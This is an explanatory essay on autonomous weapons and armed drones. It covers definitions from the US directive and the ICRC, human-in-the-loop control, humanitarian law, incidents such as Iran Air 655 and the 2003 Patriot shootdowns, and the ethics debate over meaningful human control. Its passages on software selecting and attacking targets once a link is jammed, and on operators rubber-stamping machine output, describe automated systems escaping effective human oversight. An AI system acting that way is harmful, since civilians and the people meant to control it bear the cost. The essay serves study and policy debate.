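# Autonomous Weapons and the Shift from Human-Operated to AI-Operated Drones

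## What counts as an autonomous weapon, and the law it must meet

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Examples include guns on warships that shoot down incoming missiles, flying munitions that search for an enemy radar and dive on it and, on some definitions, buried mines. Drones have brought the subject to attention beyond specialist committees. In Ukraine, soldiers under cover use live video to steer small, cheap drones into vehicles, trenches and people, and engineers on both sides of the war have been automating parts of that work. Governments, armies, lawyers and campaigners disagree about how much of it people must keep doing, and part of the disagreement is over terminology. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), published while the Pentagon was reviewing its policy,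 observed that the term "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning.

### The steps of an attack

Soldiers call the steps of an attack the "kill chain". Versions differ, but six steps are enough to describe it: find a possible target, identify what it is, decide whether to attack it, steer the weapon to it, strike, and assess the result. A person or software can perform most of these steps, and the division of work between them can change from one mission to the next.

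The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers it by live video from its own camera, usually to crash it into a target. In an example mission, a second drone films a road from higher up, and a person or program analysing the video notices a shape under the trees. The shape may be a tank, a tractor or a decoy. Automatic target recognition, software that detects and classifies objects in sensor images, can help identify it. An officer looks at the picture and decides to attack. The pilot flies the FPV drone towards the trees, sees the tank on the screen and marks it. Software can then track the tank and steer the drone through the last part of its flight, even if jamming cuts the radio link. This is called terminal guidance. The charge explodes on impact, without anyone triggering it. The second drone stays to film the tank, and a person or program judges whether it is out of action.

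The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, describes roughly this division of labour in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers. Software recognised targets, tracked them and navigated the final approach, while people decided whether to engage.

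The definitions depend on who picks the target. A drone can use software to find and identify targets, steer, strike and assess the result, and still fall outside the category if a person picks the target. Being a drone therefore doesn't make a weapon autonomous. An operator elsewhere actively controls a remotely piloted drone. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that works to promote and strengthen the law of war, long ago put such aircraft outside the category, explaining that they may have an autopilot but people select the targets and fire the weapons.

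"Automated" and "autonomous" are harder to tell apart because engineers and lawyers use the words differently. Engineers tend to call a machine automated if it carries out programmed steps, and autonomous if it can work out for itself how to reach a goal. CSIS used the words this way and found no true autonomy on the Ukrainian battlefield at the time of its study. Lawyers and diplomats mostly use "autonomous" to describe who or what selects a weapon's target, with little regard to how sophisticated the machine is. Air-defence systems that fire without a human command generally run on simple, rule-based software, as the ICRC points out in its answers to common questions on military AI, but they can still be autonomous weapons in this sense.

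### Two definitions and the cases between them

The two most often borrowed definitions of an autonomous weapon look almost identical. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which sets American policy, defines it as one that can choose and attack targets after activation "without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version used "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new text drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the change seems to make no difference.

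The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) likewise describes autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention after activation. It explains that sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, movement or a radar signal, and that the weapon strikes when the reading matches a generalised "target profile", such as the outline and speed of a type of military vehicle. The person who activates the weapon does not choose, and probably will not know, which object will trigger it, or exactly when and where.

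A mine that explodes under a vehicle fits this description, and the ICRC counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. The American directive does not apply to mines. It also has a middle category that the ICRC lacks, the semi-autonomous weapon, which is meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

If the radio link fails after the pilot marks the tank and the drone finishes the strike alone, neither definition counts the attack as autonomous, though many people would. The directive lists terminal guidance onto a selected target among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon, and the ICRC says that "locking on" to a pre-defined target does not by itself make a weapon autonomous.

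The directive and the ICRC may classify the weapon differently if the pilot marks a column of five tanks, smoke hides them, and the software picks one to hit when the picture clears. The directive treats a particular formation of tanks as a specific target group, so the weapon remains semi-autonomous. On the ICRC's account, the software seems to have selected the target, because it matched a vehicle to a profile and chose which crew to kill. But the ICRC's wording leaves room to argue that the whole column was the pre-defined target.

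| What a person selects | US Department of Defense | ICRC |
|---|---|---|
| One tank, and the pilot steers by hand until impact | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| One tank, and software steers the last stretch | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous |
| One column of tanks, and software picks which to hit | Semi-autonomous | Arguably autonomous |
| An area, and software attacks any tank of a given model there | Autonomous | Autonomous |

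Homing missiles that lock on to a target only after launch raise the same difficulty. The U.S. Department of Defense classes them as semi-autonomous if their crews use tactics that maximize the chance that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The crew then selects the target through the aim and timing of the launch, and the missile holds no record of which vehicle they meant.

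A commander's selection of a target can also become outdated. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to seek cover before the swarm arrives. The directive leaves unclear whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one. It rules out treating a general class, such as a model of tank, as a specific target group, but it sets no limit on how long a scattered formation still counts as one group. The longer the flight and the wider the search, the harder it is to predict from the commander's original choice what the drones will hit.

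### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes the person's role instead of the weapon. With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon attacks unless a supervisor stops it. With a human *out* of the loop, nobody takes part in the attack after launch. Just Security matches "in the loop" roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to the directive's operator-supervised autonomous weapons. The match is informal. According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which predates the 2023 directive, Pentagon policy did not require a human in the loop and had never used the phrase.

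The same machine can fit more than one label. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. But in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, the company's chief executive said the operator must make the final call on each target, which puts the person in the loop. The hardware would allow either arrangement, and an army could switch between them by changing its procedures.

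A larger weakness is that the labels leave out most of what makes human approval meaningful, such as enough time and information. Two soldiers might each have to press a button before a drone strikes, one with ten minutes, video from two angles and a report on who lives in the street, and the other with five seconds and a coloured box around a grey smudge. Both are in the loop, but the second will probably do what the software suggests. The ICRC warns that people under time pressure tend to over-trust a machine's output (automation bias) and may end up rubber-stamping it. The same risk applies to decision-support systems, which propose targets or actions for a person to approve. The ICRC does not class these as autonomous weapons where a human makes the decision, however little thought the human gives it.

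*Operationalising human control*, published by the military-affairs site Grounded Curiosity, holds that users need to understand both the weapon and the place where it will operate, and that some systems may have to run at human speed to make this possible. It also holds that earlier human input cannot make up for missing control during use. American policy is looser on this point and calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean constant control.

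Human control also depends on the power to refuse a strike. If the enemy jams the radio link, a supervisor on the loop cannot stop the weapon and is out of the loop until the jamming ends, even if the manual says otherwise. A weapon that fires within a fraction of a second also leaves the supervisor out of the loop, even with a perfect link. Rank can have the same effect if a junior operator may reject a target in theory but has to explain every rejection to a superior who wants more strikes.

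### What the law requires an attacker to judge

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs attacks with any weapon. Much of it is set out in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions. Its central rules on attacks are also customary law, so they bind even states that have not joined the protocol. The rules place obligations on people, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) interprets them to mean that a commander may delegate technical tasks to a machine but not the judgment that an attack is lawful. The ICRC's interpretations are influential but not binding. It is also campaigning for a new treaty, and governments disagree about what the existing rules already require.

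The rule of **distinction** requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives (Article 48). Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank nearly always meets this test. A civilian lorry that an army has borrowed to carry troops meets it only while it carries them, and a machine that searches for lorries of that shape may instead find one carrying a family out of town.

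Identifying which people may lawfully be attacked is even harder. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, which can depend on what they intend. In an example from the ICRC, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base to help the enemy is taking a direct part, but one who steals them for profit is not. A camera cannot show the thief's motive. If doubt remains, the person must be presumed a civilian under the protocol.

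**Fighters who surrender or are wounded.** Article 41 prohibits attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat* (out of the fight) through surrender, wounds or sickness. An attacker must therefore read behaviour, sometimes within seconds. States have not agreed on a single sign of surrender. Some treat a white flag as surrender, others as a request to talk. A sensor may struggle to tell a soldier laying down a rifle from one about to shoulder it. Remote warfare also makes surrender harder for human pilots to recognise. A captured Russian soldier quoted by CSIS had seen only drones, and no Ukrainian soldiers, until he surrendered. But a pilot watching live video can notice raised hands and turn away. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not carry a significant risk of violations. It adds that using them in large numbers, with no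 ability to spare the defenceless, could amount to the separate offence of denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that nobody shall survive.

**Proportionality.** Article 51 prohibits an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The attacker must forecast both the military advantage and the civilian deaths, injuries and damage, including foreseeable indirect damage, such as damage to a hospital's power supply. The attacker must then weigh the harm against the advantage, and the law gives no formula for comparing them. Both can also change quickly, since an empty street may be crowded an hour later and a bridge may lose most of its military value once the enemy has crossed it. Some states insist on measuring the advantage over an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this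 when the strikes belong together, as when several loitering munitions (flying weapons that can wait over an area before diving on a target) destroy radars to open a way through one air-defence system. It does not accept adding together the gains from unrelated strikes just because the same weapon carried them out.

**Precautions.** Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm, to give effective warning where circumstances permit, and to call off or pause an attack once it is clear that the target is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible at the time, given both humanitarian and military considerations, so the attacker must judge what more could be checked and whether another weapon would do less damage. The ICRC accepts that careful use of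 decision-support systems may help planners gather information about where civilians are. The duty to cancel, however, presupposes that someone is still watching and can intervene. In the ICRC's view, the rules may oblige a commander to use a piloted weapon if it could do the job and an autonomous one would shut out a human who might have called off the strike.

All these judgments are tied to a particular moment, but states and scholars disagree about whether an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when someone activates the weapon or when the weapon selects a target. The ICRC argues for activation, because no human judges anything after that. On this view, the user must be satisfied in advance about every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and for the whole time that it is active. A commander could plausibly do this for a munition that hunts warships for ten minutes in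 an empty stretch of sea, but it is hard to see how a commander could do it for one that spends an hour over a town looking for vehicles.

**Review of new weapons.** Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but requires legal reviews under its own directive. Reviewers must understand the weapon well enough to predict how it will behave in its normal or expected use. The ICRC considers a weapon indiscriminate by nature, and therefore unlawful in all circumstances, if its users cannot understand, predict or explain its effects.

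Machine learning makes this procedure harder to carry out, even when the first version of a weapon passes. According to the ICRC, a change that affects how the weapon selects or engages targets calls for a new review. But CSIS reported that Ukrainian companies train small recognition models so that they can retrain them quickly, because the enemy keeps changing its camouflage and decoys and a model loses accuracy without new data. If such software were selecting targets itself, a state would have to repeat the review with each update or approve versions that don't exist yet.

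## Weapons that selected their own targets before 2022

Armies and navies used weapons that selected their own targets long before machine learning. These weapons reacted to a few simple properties of a target, and their users limited the risk mainly by restricting where and for how long the weapons operated.

### Mines, ship defences and the Harpy

The mine is the oldest example. A contact mine explodes when something pushes against it. The magnetic mines that Germany laid off the British coast in 1939 reacted to the way a steel hull disturbs the earth's magnetic field, and later types responded to engine noise or to the change in water pressure under a moving ship. The person who lays a mine chooses the place and, with some types, how long it stays armed, but nobody makes any decisions after that. A mine covers a small area but may remain dangerous for decades, and it cannot distinguish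 a troopship from a ferry. Governments addressed this danger as early as 1907, when a Hague Convention required unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving their users' control.

Phalanx, which the U.S. Navy began fitting to its ships in 1980, is a rotary cannon with its own radars that serves as a ship's last defence against incoming missiles. Its computer looks for objects approaching fast on a course that threatens the ship, but does not check whether they are friendly. The gun reaches roughly a mile, which a missile flying at the speed of sound covers in about five seconds, so a person could not approve each shot in time. The crew decides when to switch Phalanx to automatic and when to hold its fire. In February 1991, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett mistakenly fired at a cloud of chaff, the metal strips that ships release to confuse radar, and several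 rounds hit the battleship USS Missouri.

Aegis defends a much larger area. It connects a warship's radar, computers and missiles, and can track many aircraft at once, far beyond the horizon seen from the deck. In its most automatic setting, it can fire at any object that matches rules the crew entered beforehand, such as a range of speeds, heights and headings. In other settings, a person must authorise the launch. The captain decides what the rules are and whether Aegis may fire without a person's approval.

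The Harpy, an Israeli-made loitering munition, flies to a chosen area and circles for a couple of hours or more, searching for radar transmissions. If a signal matches one in its library, it dives on the transmitter. Its users choose the area, the length of the search and the types of radar, but they do not know which radar will switch on, or whether any will. The Harpy therefore counts as autonomous under both the American and the ICRC definitions.

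Armies accepted these weapons largely because the signatures are narrow. Few civilian objects fly at a warship at the speed of sound or transmit like an air-defence radar. But a signature describes only the target, so a Harpy cannot distinguish a radar in a desert from one beside a block of flats. Its users have to check the radar's surroundings before launch.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, which compared the ship's data tapes, second by second, with what the crew remembered (US Department of Defense, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, 1988).

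The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared military and civilian airfield, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. Two missiles hit the airliner seven minutes later. Aegis had correctly tracked it throughout the flight as it climbed steadily inside a civilian air corridor, but the crew told their captain, Will Rogers, that it was an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship.

The F-14 label came from identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which a ship sends a radio query and an aircraft's transponder replies with a code. A sailor selected the airliner on his console just after take-off and queried it. But the area from which his equipment was set to receive replies stayed over the airfield for almost 90 seconds instead of moving with the aircraft. The equipment picked up a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty thought a military aircraft on the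 ground could have sent it, because the weather that day was carrying signals unusually far.

The mistake about altitude is harder to explain. One sailor kept calling out that the aircraft was descending while his own console showed it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested that stress had led him to fit new information to the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that someone had mistaken the falling distance figures for altitude. The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed the reports on without checking the console in front of him. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and he turned the firing key himself.

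Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. The U.S. Navy was investigating itself and lacked the flight recorder and the wreckage, but the tapes contradicted its own crew, so they are hard to dismiss as self-serving. The design still contributed, because the large screens that Rogers watched could not show altitude in real time and the IFF equipment made it easy to match a reply to the wrong aircraft. Fogarty recommended that the U.S. Navy look at changing both.

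His superiors disagreed about how much the altitude reports had mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last one might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because the aircraft was still unidentified, closing on the ship and not answering warnings. He also pointed out that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, which remained a human judgment. Crowe's first public account had repeated the crew's errors. He had described the aircraft as diving outside its corridor, but Fogarty found that it was climbing inside one, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Crist wanted to censure the air-warfare adviser, but Crowe and the defense secretary overruled him, and nobody was disciplined.

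### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In both cases, the crews trusted incorrect output from the system's software.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reconstructs the first case. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March when a battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars as the Harpy does. The computer's criteria covered such missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that an aircraft descending to land could meet them. The battery queried the Tornado by IFF and got no reply. The investigators concluded that the aircraft's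 transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display.

A second, unencrypted IFF code might have identified the aircraft, but the battery did not have the codes loaded. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. They had about a minute to decide, and their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. The investigators thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited.

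The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found a wider problem in the army's "largely automatic" operating procedure for Patriot and in its training, which taught operators to trust the software. That approach makes sense under heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms in such a war, compared with nine real attacks. The board still judged the missile defence a substantial success, since none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths.

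The machine misclassified the Tornado, but people had written the criteria, trained the crew to fire quickly and sent the battery into action without its full communications. The crew's approval added little protection because it was based on a symbol that the same software had produced. *Patriot Wars* (2017), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, presented the shootdowns as lessons for armies to consider before adopting more autonomous weapons. Researchers have since run experiments on this kind of automation bias.

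The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more control. That remedy fits the Tornado case better than the downing of Iran Air 655, where the ship's crew had control but acted on a mistaken belief despite accurate data.

### Predator and Reaper

People selected the targets for the drones that became famous after 2001. The United States began firing missiles from the Predator in Afghanistan that year, and the larger Reaper entered service in 2007. A pilot and a sensor operator, often on another continent, controlled the aircraft by satellite. They watched live video, usually along with intelligence analysts, and a commander authorised the strike. The pilot fired, and the sensor operator kept a laser on the target for the missile to follow.

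A Reaper cost tens of millions of dollars, and the U.S. Air Force bought only a few hundred. Each needed a large staff on the ground. Because there were so few aircraft and a flight could last most of a day, the air force could have a crew decide each strike. It also flew them mostly against enemies who could neither jam the satellite link nor shoot the aircraft down.

People could watch a target for hours and still misidentify it. On 29 August 2021, American personnel used a drone to follow a car around Kabul for about eight hours and mistook its driver, an aid worker, for an Islamic State bomber. The strike that followed killed ten civilians, including the driver and seven children. The U.S. military at first defended the strike, then admitted the mistake the following month.

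### Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020

In the autumn of 2020, Azerbaijan fought Armenian forces for 44 days over Nagorno-Karabakh and showed what a smaller state could do with cheaper drones. Its best-known aircraft was the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, which costs a fraction of the price of a Reaper. Operators fly it remotely, much as they fly the Reaper, finding targets on video and guiding small bombs to them with a laser. TB2s destroyed tanks, guns and air-defence launchers, and located targets for Azerbaijan's artillery.

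Azerbaijan also used Israeli loitering munitions, including the Harop, a descendant of the Harpy that carries a camera. The operator can watch the Harop's video, choose a target and call off the dive. Azerbaijan sent old An-2 biplanes, converted to fly without pilots, over the front to find Armenian air defences. Launchers that fired at the biplanes revealed their own positions, and drones or artillery could then attack them.

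Azerbaijan's many published videos of the strikes show what the weapons hit but not who or what selected each target. The Harop can home in on radar signals or attack a target that an operator chose, so the footage does not establish that any weapon in this war selected a target by itself. The evidence better supports a change in cost and numbers, with people still choosing most or all of the targets.

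The results also depended on the opponent's defences. In Libya, Turkey supplied TB2s to the government in Tripoli. The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) recorded that Russian-made Pantsir missile systems easily destroyed them at first. The TB2s did better in 2020, after Turkey brought in warships, ground-based air defences and jamming equipment to protect the government's forces.

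### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Two sentences in the same UN report made another Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, the standard example of a machine that had hunted people. This was years before a July 2026 strike in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, raised the same question. The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter that dives on its target. An operator can fly it by hand or let it steer itself by machine vision, according to a Verge article that the ICRC reprinted in its casebook.

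The passage concerns the 2020 retreat from Tripoli of forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The experts wrote that unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops. They gave the Kargu-2 as an example of the autonomous systems, which they described as "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

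The word "or" makes it unclear which weapon attacked whom, and the government's side was also flying TB2s, which have human operators. The statement about connectivity describes how the munitions were programmed, and a weapon can attack without a data link in two ways. A person may have selected the target before the link ended, leaving only terminal guidance to the weapon, or the software may have searched for a target after launch, as "find" suggests. The experts did not describe a particular Kargu-2 attack, with a date, place and target, that could settle the matter.

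The UN experts also did not report that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) acknowledged that it was unclear whether anyone had died, but described the experts as implying that people had. *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war institute at the West Point military academy, noted that the UN report does not state with certainty that such systems killed people. The Verge added to the confusion by writing that Haftar's forces had "suffered significant casualties" from the drone attacks, but the UN report uses those words about the Pantsir missile systems.

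The date is also less firm than many accounts suggest. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) placed the drone's likely use in March 2020. The government announced its offensive that month, but the UN Panel of Experts on Libya said it identified the Kargu-2 on 27 May. The experts were investigating breaches of an arms embargo, so they needed to show that Turkey had sent the drone to Libya, not how it had selected its targets. Their annex on the Kargu-2 is a single infographic.

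The manufacturer, the Turkish state-owned company STM, denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. But The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* reported that STM had advertised the drone as using machine learning to classify objects so that it could "select and engage targets". Neither statement is good evidence of what operators did in Libya, because STM had a commercial reason to make the drone sound advanced and a political reason to play down its autonomy once the UN report became news.

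The experts' list of weapons delivered to the Tripoli government's forces also includes a Harpy, which they identified on 6 April 2020, seven weeks before the Kargu-2. Its inclusion does not prove that it hit anything, but there is much less doubt that it was designed to select its own targets.

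## The demand for meaningful human control, 2007–2022

The ethical dispute over autonomous weapons began more than a decade before the Kargu-2 reached Libya. People still piloted the armed drones of the time, so both sides argued mainly about machines that had not yet been built.

### Arkin's case for robots that obey the law

In 2007 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed control software for a robot that would fire only when the law of war allowed it. His 117-page report soon had readers outside robotics, including the security writer Bruce Schneier (2008), who called it fascinating in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*.

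Arkin's main device was an "ethical governor", a program that sits between the robot's targeting software and its weapons and checks each proposed shot. The robot may fire only if its orders call for the attack and no prohibition taken from the law of war rules it out, and it must then choose a weapon and aim that keep civilian harm within a limit. In one simulation, a robotic aircraft found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor withheld fire because its rules protected cemeteries. But the simulation supplied the fighters' identities, and identifying fighters is among the hardest judgments in a real attack.

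Arkin argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that robots would behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly. A robot feels no fear or anger, and because it does not need to protect itself, it can hold its fire until the target is certain. It could combine data from more sensors than a person can, and do it faster, and it could report crimes by the soldiers beside it. Arkin also thought robots could avoid "scenario fulfillment", the tendency to fit new information to what one already expects, which Navy specialists suspected in the crew of the USS Vincennes.

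Arkin used an official 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq as evidence of how people behave. About 10 percent reported mistreating civilians by hitting or kicking them or by damaging property unnecessarily. Only 47 percent of the soldiers and 38 percent of the marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect. Forty-five percent of the soldiers and 60 percent of the marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant.

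The survey is good evidence that soldiers fall short, but not that robots would do better. An armed drone would not replace the soldier who kicks a civilian during a house search. Some of the causes of civilian deaths that Arkin listed, such as ethnic cleansing and collective punishment, are policies, and a robot would carry them out if its owner programmed it to. The record of older weapons is mixed. Aegis had the right data when the Vincennes crew got it wrong, but the absence of fear did not prevent Patriot software from mistaking a British Tornado for a missile.

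Arkin wrote that his case depended on engineers turning the law into rules a machine could apply, keeping the robot within them, and finding a way to correct it after a violation. They would also need software much better at telling fighters from civilians, and a clear way to assign responsibility before each mission. He called these problems daunting and thought it too early to say whether the project would succeed. He considered a ban premature, but wanted armies to introduce such weapons gradually and under restrictions. In a 2014 article in the military-ethics journal Ethik und Militär, he also listed dangers that even a law-abiding robot could bring, including that governments might go to war more readily.

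Arkin compares a robot with whatever it would replace, so his argument would favour a robot over an artillery barrage if the robot killed fewer civilians. It is not an argument against artillery or mines as such.

### *Losing Humanity* and the Heyns report

In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC) published *Losing Humanity*, a report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before anyone built them. The following April, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, a coalition of civil-society groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to press for the ban. In 2012, some experts expected such weapons within 20 to 30 years, but by 2016 Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* cited experts who thought they could arrive within "years, not decades".

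*Losing Humanity* gives the example of a frightened mother running after her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier can recognise her fear and the children's game, but a machine might register two armed people and a third running towards it. The report concluded that robots could not make the judgments that distinction and proportionality require. It also treated emotion as a safeguard, because compassion sometimes leads soldiers to refuse to fire on civilians. A dictator who doubted his troops could use autonomous weapons instead, since they cannot refuse.

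The toy-gun example depends on technical limits, so it would no longer apply if software could tell toys from rifles and a game from an attack. But better software would not remove the danger of an obedient robot army, because the ruler who owned the robots could delete any instruction to refuse orders.

Artillery shells cannot recognise a toy gun either, but officers choose where the shells land and must make the legal judgments before firing. The objection applies to a weapon that takes over those judgments. It applies fully to mines, which explode with nobody there to recognise a child or show mercy, and Human Rights Watch had also campaigned against anti-personnel mines.

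Christof Heyns gave Arkin's side more credit in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013). Heyns, a South African lawyer, was the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings. He accepted that robots would not kill out of revenge or panic, would not rape, and could leave a digital record for investigators. He expected their ability to comply with the law to vary. A robot that only returned fire on a conventional battlefield might comply, but one that had to distinguish a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter might not. He added that armies could have a duty to use robots that complied better than humans.

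He also feared that leaders would go to war more often if their own soldiers faced no danger, so total deaths could rise even if each war killed fewer people. That concern does not depend on how well the robots work, but it also applies to remotely piloted drones such as the Predator and Reaper, whose crews were already out of danger.

Heyns objected mainly on principle. He asked whether it was inherently wrong to let robots decide whom to kill, even if they saved lives on average. He thought a human had to make that decision and bear the moral burden of each death. "War without reflection is mechanical slaughter," he told the UN Human Rights Council, according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*. He asked governments to adopt national moratoria while they worked out a common policy.

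### The argument from dignity

Writers usually express this principle in terms of human dignity. The law may permit an army to kill an enemy soldier, but on this view the soldier is still entitled to have another person consider the decision, because a machine does not understand what a death is. The philosopher Peter Asaro made a legal version of the argument in *On Banning Autonomous Lethal Systems*. He argued that the rules of distinction, proportionality and military necessity implicitly require human judgment, so nobody may delegate the decision to a machine.

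The dignity argument would apply even to a robot that never hit a civilian, so greater accuracy does not answer it. Older weapons pose a harder challenge to the argument, because a mine also kills whoever steps on it without anyone having considered that person. Heyns accepted the comparison and counted this lack of consideration among the reasons for the landmine ban. But the 1997 treaty bans only anti-personnel mines, and much of the case for it rested on the civilians whom mines kept killing after wars had ended.

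Artillery crews who shell a trench ten kilometres away do not know who is in it and do not weigh each life. A defender of the dignity argument can reply that an officer still decided to kill whoever was in that trench at that moment. But an officer who launches a Harpy has also decided to kill whoever is operating a radar in the search area. The two decisions differ in how closely they relate to the people who die. Because this is a difference of degree, it is hard to justify an absolute ban on grounds of dignity alone.

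Philosophers who shared the concern about dignity disagreed about how much weight to give it. Sharkey (2018) pointed out that other weapons compromise dignity too, and advised critics not to rely on it alone. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer advised campaigners to put dignity first. Robert Sparrow concluded in *Robots and Respect* that the case for calling such weapons evil in themselves was weaker than critics had sometimes claimed, but strong enough to support a ban. Heyns used some of his strongest language about policing, where the law restricts killing far more than in war. ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) quotes him as calling the use of unmanned systems in policing an "affront to human dignity".

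Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz later used a related argument against Arkin. In *Crimes of Dispassion* they argued that autonomous weapons also dehumanise the people who use them, because making killing an authorised routine wears down moral restraint. If so, removing fear and anger does not make an army humane. Their argument also applies to some extent to any killing that an army has turned into routine office work, including strikes by piloted drones.

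### Article 36 proposes a standard

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), by Article 36, a British campaign group named after the rule on reviewing new weapons. *Killer Robots* criticised British policy, which seemed inconsistent. A minister had just promised Parliament that weapons would always be under human control, but a 2011 paper on military doctrine had described a drone that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds. The doctrine paper said that letting the drone fire on the basis of its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and that this would be legal if the system assessed the legal principles properly.

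Article 36 rejected the idea that proportionality was a problem for software to solve, because the law asks people to make a moral choice. It also saw that "human control" by itself excluded almost nothing, since somebody always sets some limits on a mission. It therefore demanded meaningful control over each individual attack, with three requirements:

- The operator and planners have adequate information about the target area, the reason for suggesting a particular object as a target, the aim of the mission and the weapon's likely effects.
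- A person starts the attack by a positive action.
- The people who assess the information and carry out the attack are accountable for the outcome.

Article 36 accepted that one attack might include several objects. But it thought control would stop being meaningful if a weapon carried out multiple attacks that each needed a new assessment of the target, the surroundings and the likely harm.

UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that as the phrase "meaningful human control" spread, people were leaving out "over individual attacks". Without those words, it was unclear whether a person had to control the weapon, its targeting functions or each attack. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots also shifted its emphasis from a ban to meaningful human control. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in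 weapons systems* does not treat this as a radical change of strategy, because the older arguments of principle support a very strict reading of the phrase.

### Two accounts of meaningful control

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) started from the way soldiers already use weapons. They imagined a person in a room who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light comes on. This person knows nothing about the target, so the control is not meaningful. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range also depends entirely on sensors and computers, and may have only seconds to decide, but the pilot understands the missile and the situation and makes a judgment about both.

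They drew three components of meaningful human control from such cases: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; operators have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their actions are lawful; and design, testing and training give operators effective control over the weapon.

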